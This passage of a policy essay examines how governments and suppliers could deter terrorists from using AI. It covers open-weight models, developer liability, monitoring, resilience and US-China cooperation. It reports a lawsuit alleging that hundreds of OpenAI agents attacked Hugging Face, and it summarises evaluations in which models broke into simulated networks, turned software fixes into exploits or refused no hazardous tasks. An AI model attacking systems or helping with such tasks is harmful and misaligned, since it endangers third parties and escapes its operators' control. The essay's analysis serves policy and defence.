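Open-weight models lag further behind on secret tests, which suggests that public tests may overstate their abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. But most of the estimates fall between three and ten months. Later tests by the British institute fit this range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model whose weights became public in November performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June.

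Defenders may get more time than this. Raschka points out that companies may have had equally good models privately before releasing them, so anyone they warned could have started preparing earlier. The largest open-weight models also need more powerful machines than most people own. But hardly any of the estimates cover biology, and AISI warns that its results on hacking do not carry over to other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological tasks and hacking. The model refused none of the hazardous tasks SaferAI set.

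Raschka's figures also show that one country can do little alone. If only American companies stopped publishing weights, attackers would still have the best open-weight model, which is Chinese. If only Chinese companies stopped, the lag would grow from about three months to about six.

### Suppliers with something to lose

Terrorist groups will probably rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and freely available tools instead of building their own, as CSIS expects. Governments can use fines, lawsuits and the loss of customers to threaten the companies that supply these tools. How well this works depends on what the law requires of each company.

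#### AI developers

Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause serious harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. They prefer this to licensing because the best safeguards change from year to year and few officials know enough to specify them. A developer that expected to pay for disasters would have a reason to keep improving its safeguards without being told to.

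However, a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and a new safeguard would cut its yearly probability from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard would save the public $5 billion a year on average. A developer worth $100 billion would save only $500 million, because bankruptcy limits its loss, and a start-up worth $1 billion would save $5 million. Both would be willing to spend far less on the safeguard than it is worth to the public. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A government can reduce it by requiring insurance, or by fining careless companies before anyone is harmed.

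California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. In 2024, the state's governor vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from enabling mass-casualty attacks.

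In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tested an older kind of liability by suing OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His office began investigating after the attack, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, that OpenAI had deliberately left protections out of the models it was testing, and that the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

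The state is relying on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, neither of which mentions AI. A victory would show that courts can punish a developer for careless testing without new legislation. It would be less relevant to a case in which a terrorist misuses a finished product, because the developer could argue that the customer is to blame, whereas nobody outside OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face.

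That argument has protected technology companies before. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter had helped the Islamic State attack a nightclub in Istanbul, because the group had used Twitter as many other people did and the company had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack. This defence might be harder to use for an AI developer whose model had answered the attacker's questions one by one, but the ruling does not settle that.

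Lawsuits can also take a long time. Californian cities and counties sued makers of lead paint under public nuisance law in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A company that plans decades ahead would still care about such a penalty, but the executives who approved the product might have retired by then.

#### Cloud providers and chip sellers

An attacker who downloads a large open-weight model may have to rent computers to run it. The rental company may not monitor how the computers are used, but it can ask who the customer is and refuse to serve them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training projects. It had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. American law already forbids providers from serving people and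 groups under sanctions, but this helps only if providers know who their customers are.

The United States has required licences to export advanced chips to China since 2022, and it later extended the requirement to many other destinations. The rules were meant mainly to slow China's military, and it is much harder to stop a small group that wants a few chips to run a model that has already been trained.

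#### Sellers of synthetic DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer. These companies are good candidates for deterrence because they have valuable reputations, deal with a physical product, and could be ruined by a mistake. If they refuse an order, the attacker doesn't get the DNA from them, even if he is too impatient to be deterred himself.

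American rules have covered only part of the market. A 2024 federal policy required researchers with government grants to buy from companies that screened their orders, but it did not bind people spending their own money. Companies that didn't screen stood to lose the grant-funded researchers as customers, but a company that sold mainly to private buyers could ignore the policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

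#### Financiers

The law is strictest on money. Anyone who knowingly gives money, goods or services to a group on the American terrorist list can go to prison for 20 years, or for life if somebody dies as a result. This applies to companies too: in 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $778 million for paying the Islamic State and another armed group to keep its plant in Syria running. Banks must also check their customers and report suspicious payments, so they can be punished for carelessness as well as for deliberate help.

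That is a useful model for the other suppliers. A law that punishes companies only if they know they are helping a terrorist gives them a reason not to find out. But financial controls may matter less as attacks become cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost $46, which someone could pay from his wages without needing a financier.

### Account checks, monitoring and the police

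When a company finds signs of a plot in a user's conversations, it can ask the user for identification, limit what the model will do for them, close their account or tell the police. An arrest before the attack stops even someone who does not fear prison, so monitoring can work without deterring anyone. It may also deter some people, since the certainty of being caught matters more for deterrence than the length of the prison sentence.

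OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. These were organised groups, many of which ran scams, spread propaganda or worked on hacking, and few of which were planning to kill people. The figure shows that the company finds some misuse, but not what share of dangerous users it misses or how many found another service after a ban.

Closing an account may not be enough to prevent an attack. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over messages about gun violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police might not have been able to prevent the killings even if OpenAI had called them, but the ban could only restrict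 the person's use of a chatbot, not their access to guns.

OpenAI later said it had changed its criteria for contacting the police. American companies have largely had to set such criteria themselves. Federal law requires online services to report child abuse images they find, but it has not imposed a similar general duty to report plans for violence.

A lower threshold would cause more false alarms. In an earlier example, a system that was 99 per cent accurate flagged 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Suppose trained staff then read the flagged conversations, clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the plotters. The police would receive reports on about 89 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, so roughly one report in twelve would be correct. A police force could investigate that many, but reading 100,000 private conversations is expensive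 and intrusive. Some of those people will have been distressed and looking for help, and others like them may stop talking if they expect the police to call.

Staff also need to know what to look for. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilists use the same AI tools in different ways, so a general test for "violent extremist content" will miss a good deal. They want developers to test models against each kind of extremist and publish information about the tests. They also recommend that AI companies, social media platforms and outside researchers share warning signs through regular channels. One company may see a man's questions about explosives while another sees his threats, and neither may be alarming alone. The same channels could also spread a false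 accusation from one company to all the others.

None of this constrains a person who runs an open-weight model on his own machine. For this reason, Nicholas Generous, Brian Cook and Jason Pruet, who have worked on AI at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, are pessimistic about the whole approach. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), they write that open models are close behind industry models and that the United States cannot control what foreign countries release. They considered safeguards, stronger efforts to intercept weapons and a modern form of civil defence, and concluded that they had "not found a satisfactory way of responding".

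### Making attacks less likely to work

Better defences can restore deterrence that AI has undone. In the earlier example, AI raised a group's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent, so that it expected to gain 90 from an attack and lose 80. If its target's defences cut that chance to 70 per cent, the group would expect to gain only 70, less than its expected loss, and would hold back again. This effect is called deterrence by denial. The same defences would also help against an attacker who ignored punishment, who might still go ahead but would succeed 70 per cent of the time instead of 90.

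Vaccines and disease monitoring can reduce the harm an attacker expects to cause. If cases of a new disease double every four days, detecting it twelve days sooner means the response begins with one-eighth as many cases. Someone who hopes to kill millions would have less reason to use a disease as a weapon. Toner's suggestions include better monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine.

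The buffer is long enough for some of these measures but not others. Filling a warehouse with masks might take a few months. In 2020 scientists took about eleven months to go from the new coronavirus's genome to the first authorised vaccine in a Western country, and an international programme now aims to do it in 100 days. Decades of research have not yet produced a vaccine that works against all kinds of influenza. Governments therefore have to start the slow projects well before an AI model makes them urgent. Toner thought in 2025 that the time to prepare for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

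Software seems better suited to a short buffer, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. But their owners have to install it. WannaCry exploited a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but the British hospitals it infected had not installed the fix or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it automatically.

AI has made even short delays in delivering security fixes dangerous. Publishing a fix also reveals the weakness to anyone who studies it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A six-month buffer is little help here, since the attacker needs only the days between a fix's publication and its delivery.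 The obvious remedy is for developers to deliver fixes faster and, where they can, to keep them secret until then.

Many repairs are also arriving at once. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many serious weaknesses that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects disclosures to take a long time to level off and cites a report that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert still takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are finding and repairing weaknesses. That is plausible for large companies, but a small water utility may have nobody to install the repairs.

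Toner acknowledges that preparation may not be enough. Several threats might arrive together, or somebody might find a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. Generous and colleagues add that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. Resilience has an advantage over most other measures because the spending would be useful even if no terrorist ever attacked. Hospitals and computer networks also need protection from natural epidemics and ordinary criminals.

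### Would one such person justify watching everyone?

A defence that stops nearly all attacks may not be enough if a single success could destroy a civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this possibility by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been useful or had mixed effects, but a future one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current.

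The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Technological progress may eventually give very many people the ability to cause mass destruction.
2. People's motives vary so much that a few of them would use it, even at the cost of their own lives.
3. Threats of punishment would not stop those few, and ordinary police forces could not catch all of them in time.
4. Civilisation would therefore probably be destroyed unless governments could watch people closely enough to intervene before an attack.

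Bostrom described what such surveillance might involve. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would flag recordings of suspicious behaviour for officers to watch. He did not recommend building this system immediately, and he acknowledged that it could help a tyrant. But he argued that if the world is vulnerable in this way, people who reject mass surveillance have to explain what else would save it.

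One objection is that surveillance on this scale would harm billions of innocent people. People who know an official may be listening will be more careful about criticising the government, consulting a lawyer or talking to a journalist. Bostrom could reply that losing these freedoms is better than dying, but that reply is only as strong as the evidence that a black ball exists. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups threaten the survival of society, though they thought this might only reflect the technology of the time.

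Abuse of power is a more serious problem for the argument, because it could create a catastrophe of its own. Small abuses happen even under legal supervision. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency reported twelve cases over ten years in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance powers, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. A government that could watch every citizen all the time might also become impossible to remove. If surveillance cut the risk of devastation from 10 to 2 per cent, and permanent tyranny were half as bad as devastation, the system would be worth having only if it carried less than a 16 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. Nobody knows the real values of any of these numbers, and the officials who would run the system have an interest in underestimating the risk of tyranny.

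The surveillance would also have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to use Bostrom's easy bomb, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still let about eight succeed. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, it could miss no more than about one in 800,000 attackers. It would need to work just as well in eastern Congo and other places where the government cannot staff a customs post. It would also have to watch its own officers, since some of them might share the attackers' aims.

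Toner regards proposals for totalitarian surveillance as a reason to prefer resilience. Monitoring a few dangerous materials is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone, and could stop many biological plots because a pathogen's maker needs supplies that most people never buy. But a cyberattack may require only a computer and a downloaded model, so repairing the target is more practical than watching everyone who owns a computer.

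## Will governments cooperate to keep dangerous AI from these actors?

A government can repair its own country's computers, but it needs a foreign government's help to stop a company in that country from publishing a model that helps someone break into them. Governments can reward and punish one another for decades, so they may be able to keep an agreement that no terrorist group would sign. The most important agreement would be between the United States and China, whose companies make most of the leading models.

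### The case for a shared interest

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Members of both delegations have written essays on misuse by non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan argues that the United States and China have a common interest because a terrorist could use AI to attack either country's power grid, banks or public health, and he proposes three kinds of cooperation.

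The first is a common set of safeguards, so that users refused by one model cannot turn to a laxer one. Boko Haram's trained users have already sometimes tried another chatbot when the first refused. Suppose that American chatbots refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests, Chinese ones refuse 60 per cent, and the refusals are independent. Someone who tries one of each would get help 43 per cent of the time. If both refused 95 per cent, that would fall to about 10 per cent.

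Chan also wants the two countries to exchange information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts and the model's answers. This could reveal a plot that crosses borders. The two governments have shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before. But a prompt that got past one company's safeguards would also be useful to the other country's hackers, a risk Chan does not discuss.

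The third proposal is a crisis line for attacks that a non-state actor disguises as the work of a state. Suppose that after an attack on American hospitals, officials in Washington see a 30 per cent chance that China was responsible. A denial by telephone would not change their estimate, because a guilty government would deny it too. Now suppose an innocent China could produce convincing server records 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 20 per cent of the time. Convincing records would then reduce the chance of Chinese guilt to about 10 per cent. The line would therefore be most useful if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange. Both sides would also have to answer it, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

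### Reservations on both sides

The other contributors support cooperation but doubt that these measures would be enough. The American scholar Michael O'Hanlon points out that laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than nuclear plants, and that governments have never agreed on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons. O'Hanlon expects the measures to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and suggests that China and Taiwan will eventually have to find a way to coexist that both can accept.

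Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, wants the two governments to build trust by starting with small, specific projects, such as safeguards on how models answer chemical and biological questions. Qi thinks the danger depends on local conditions as well as on what a model can do. An AI tool for designing organisms, for example, is most dangerous where laboratories have little oversight and materials cross borders easily. Qi would therefore rather help poorer countries enforce rules than limit the spread of AI in general, because such limits might hold back those countries' development.

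Zheng Lefeng, also from the Chinese delegation, argues that a deal between two countries cannot work for long if attackers can turn to a third. Zheng still sees this as an easier subject than most, because the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from outsiders without restricting either country's AI development.

That is true of chatbot safeguards but less true of open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ban on publishing the strongest ones, which would restrict how Chinese and American companies compete and deprive poorer countries of free models. Chinese reservations are therefore strongest about restricting open-weight models, which currently have the weakest controls.

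### What the governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far promised in writing to talk about AI, but not to restrict it. Their officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved nothing substantive. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Before they met again in Washington on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

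The governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after that summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant clauses from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's text. The Americans expected the next meeting "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. Neither government's clause defines an incident, mentions terrorists or limits what a company may publish.

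According to China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The clauses that both governments published contain no commitment to do so.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but does not describe them. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has a single sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view and mentions neither guardrails nor the dialogue due that month.

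The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement concerns the two governments' own armed forces, so even if both keep to it, it would not stop a terrorist from using a chatbot.

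The two sides were still far apart that week. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A technological lead might help protect American computers, but hackers would still have those models.

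### What the United Nations has done

The United Nations has mostly held meetings on the subject. In April 2025 its Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) took part in a conference in St Petersburg on laws against terrorist use of AI. The resulting document, UNOCT's *Legislative Regulation of Measures to Counter the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), carries a warning that it is not a set of official conclusions. UNICRI's *Building Operational Capacities for the Use of AI in Counter-Terrorism* (2025) describes an event in New York that December on how governments could use AI against terrorists.

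In June 2026 the heads of national counter-terrorism agencies met at a UN conference, where one session covered helping states counter the misuse of AI (United Nations, 2026). Member states were also reviewing the UN's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, and the United Arab Emirates used the review to call for cooperation against extremists' misuse of AI, according to Gulf News' *Urges cooperation to stop terrorists exploiting AI and new technologies*. Such calls may influence national laws, but the strategy is a General Assembly resolution, so even a strong passage on AI would not be legally binding.

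The UN Security Council can bind states, as it did with Resolution 1540. The resolution imposes duties on biological weapons that apply whether or not AI is involved, but it does not cover cyberattacks.

### Who gains from publishing a model?

A country that gives away strong AI models can win users, customers and influence abroad, while people everywhere share the risk of misuse. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) notes that China was courting other countries with open-source AI even as it discussed guardrails with the United States. By July, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026).

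Suppose that the United States and China each decide whether their companies may publish a model that could help terrorists. A country that publishes alone gains 10. If both publish, they compete for the same users and gain 4 each. Once either model is public, each of the two countries loses 8 from attacks and the rest of the world loses 24. A second model adds no further harm. The table shows the result for the country making the choice.

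| | The other country restricts | The other country publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | −8 |
| Publish | 2 | −4 |

Each country does better by publishing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer the 0 they get from mutual restraint to the −4 they get if both publish. This prisoner's dilemma repeats with each new generation of models. If each country can see what the other publishes, restraint requires a discount factor of only one third. The long-lived government in the earlier example had 0.94, and even the president who might soon leave office had 0.71. On these invented numbers, governments should care enough about the future to keep an agreement.

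With different numbers, the United States and China might have no reason to make a deal. If free models mostly attracted new users instead of taking them from a rival, each country might gain 9 when both published. Each would then end up with 1, compared with 0 if both held back. The rest of the world would still lose 24, but it would have no say in a deal between Washington and Beijing.

### One lax supplier

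A third country can spoil the agreement even if the first two keep it. Suppose ten countries can produce a dangerous model, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its companies from publishing it. The chance that at least one fails is about 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only two countries can produce it. Organisations in France and the United Arab Emirates have published open-weight models too, and the number of possible suppliers will grow as the cost of matching an older model falls.

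A government that expects someone else to publish dangerous AI soon has little reason to hold its own companies back, since the harm will come anyway and foreign companies will get the customers. It might still agree to a short delay to give defenders time to prepare. Zheng proposes starting with an understanding between the United States and China, then extending it through the United Nations. The two countries could also offer chips and technical help to countries that comply, but they are currently in a dispute with each other over chips.

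### Governments that find armed groups useful

Some governments support or tolerate armed or criminal groups. Iran has supplied Hezbollah for decades, and Russia has tolerated ransomware gangs that attack foreign companies. Such a government would gain little from helping others identify these groups. It might still cooperate against biological weapons, because an epidemic could reach its own cities, whereas it can tell a ransomware gang to leave certain countries alone.

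Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that China blames for attacks, from one of its terrorist lists. UN members have failed for decades to agree on a general convention against terrorism, partly because they cannot settle on a definition. If China sent American companies a list of users it considered dangerous, the companies would have to consider whether some of those users were peaceful dissidents. Sharing information only about attempts to make weapons of mass destruction would avoid many of these disputes.

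### Which broken promises would show?

Some promises about AI would be fairly easy for other governments to check, and others almost impossible.

| Promise | How another government could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest models unpublished | Watch the sites where people download them | A deliberate leak that looks like a theft |
| Make AI services refuse dangerous requests | Pose as an ordinary user and ask | A private version with weaker safeguards |
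| Share information about offenders | Compare it with its own intelligence | People it has never heard of |
| Give armed groups no help with AI | Spy on the groups and their sponsors | Advice, which needs no shipment |

The American investigators who obtained attack plans from four chatbots needed only ordinary accounts. Chinese and American officials could test each other's AI services in the same way. Common safeguards for these services would be a good place to start because each side could check them from outside, as with the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They would also suit Qi's preference for small steps.

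Detecting a breach is less useful when nobody can reverse it. If a Chinese company published a forbidden model, the United States would know within hours, but terrorists could keep their copies however severely the United States retaliated. The threat of retaliation would therefore have to prevent the first breach. It could also fail by accident, because a thief might steal a model that a government had tried to protect, and the government might then be punished as if it had published the model itself.

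### What carries over from nuclear security

Rival governments have cooperated to keep another dangerous technology from terrorists. Morgan explains that the two sides in the Cold War had good reasons to cooperate on avoiding accidents and unauthorised use because they expected their conflict to continue. American and Chinese leaders could likewise agree on safeguards against terrorists while still seeing each other as rivals.

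Zheng attributes the success of nuclear controls to strict control of critical materials, legal duties on governments to regulate their own companies and citizens, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. No non-state group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, but that must be partly because nuclear weapons are hard to build.

The first of these conditions hardly applies to AI. A crude uranium bomb needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which only a few facilities can make and which inspectors can weigh. Over fifty countries had material suitable for weapons in the early 1990s, but by 2020 more than half had got rid of nearly all of it. Governments cannot remove a published AI model from a country in this way. Tracking advanced chips is more like nuclear control, but it does little about models that already exist.

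The legal duties used in nuclear security would be easier to copy. Each government could require its own companies to test models, protect the weights and report thefts, as many already require nuclear operators to protect uranium. But treaties are slow to change. In July 2005, members of the main convention on protecting nuclear material agreed to strengthen it, and the changes took effect in May 2016. Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones within months, so an agreement that took that long would come far too late for any particular model. Governments would need rules they could update without negotiating a new treaty each time.

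The third condition is partly met, since hardly any government would defend using AI to start an epidemic. But the nuclear rule is simpler, because a private person has no legitimate reason to own bomb-grade uranium, whereas millions of people have good reasons to own a capable AI model, including some who use it to study diseases. A rule for AI would have to distinguish between uses, which are harder to detect than possession.

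Practical help for weaker countries can also be extended from nuclear security to AI. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure nuclear material in Russia and its neighbours, which made theft harder whether or not a thief feared punishment. Rich countries could similarly pay for laboratory inspections and software repairs in places that cannot afford them. But Russia ended most of the nuclear cooperation in late 2014, after its seizure of Crimea, although both countries still had reason to fear a stolen bomb. The United States and China have several disputes that could disrupt cooperation on AI in the same way, even if both want to stop terrorists.

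The nuclear experience is most useful for controlling the physical things an attacker needs besides AI. O'Hanlon recommends screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. Governments could require all suppliers to do this and to report suspicious orders to one another, so that a buyer refused in one country could not order from another.
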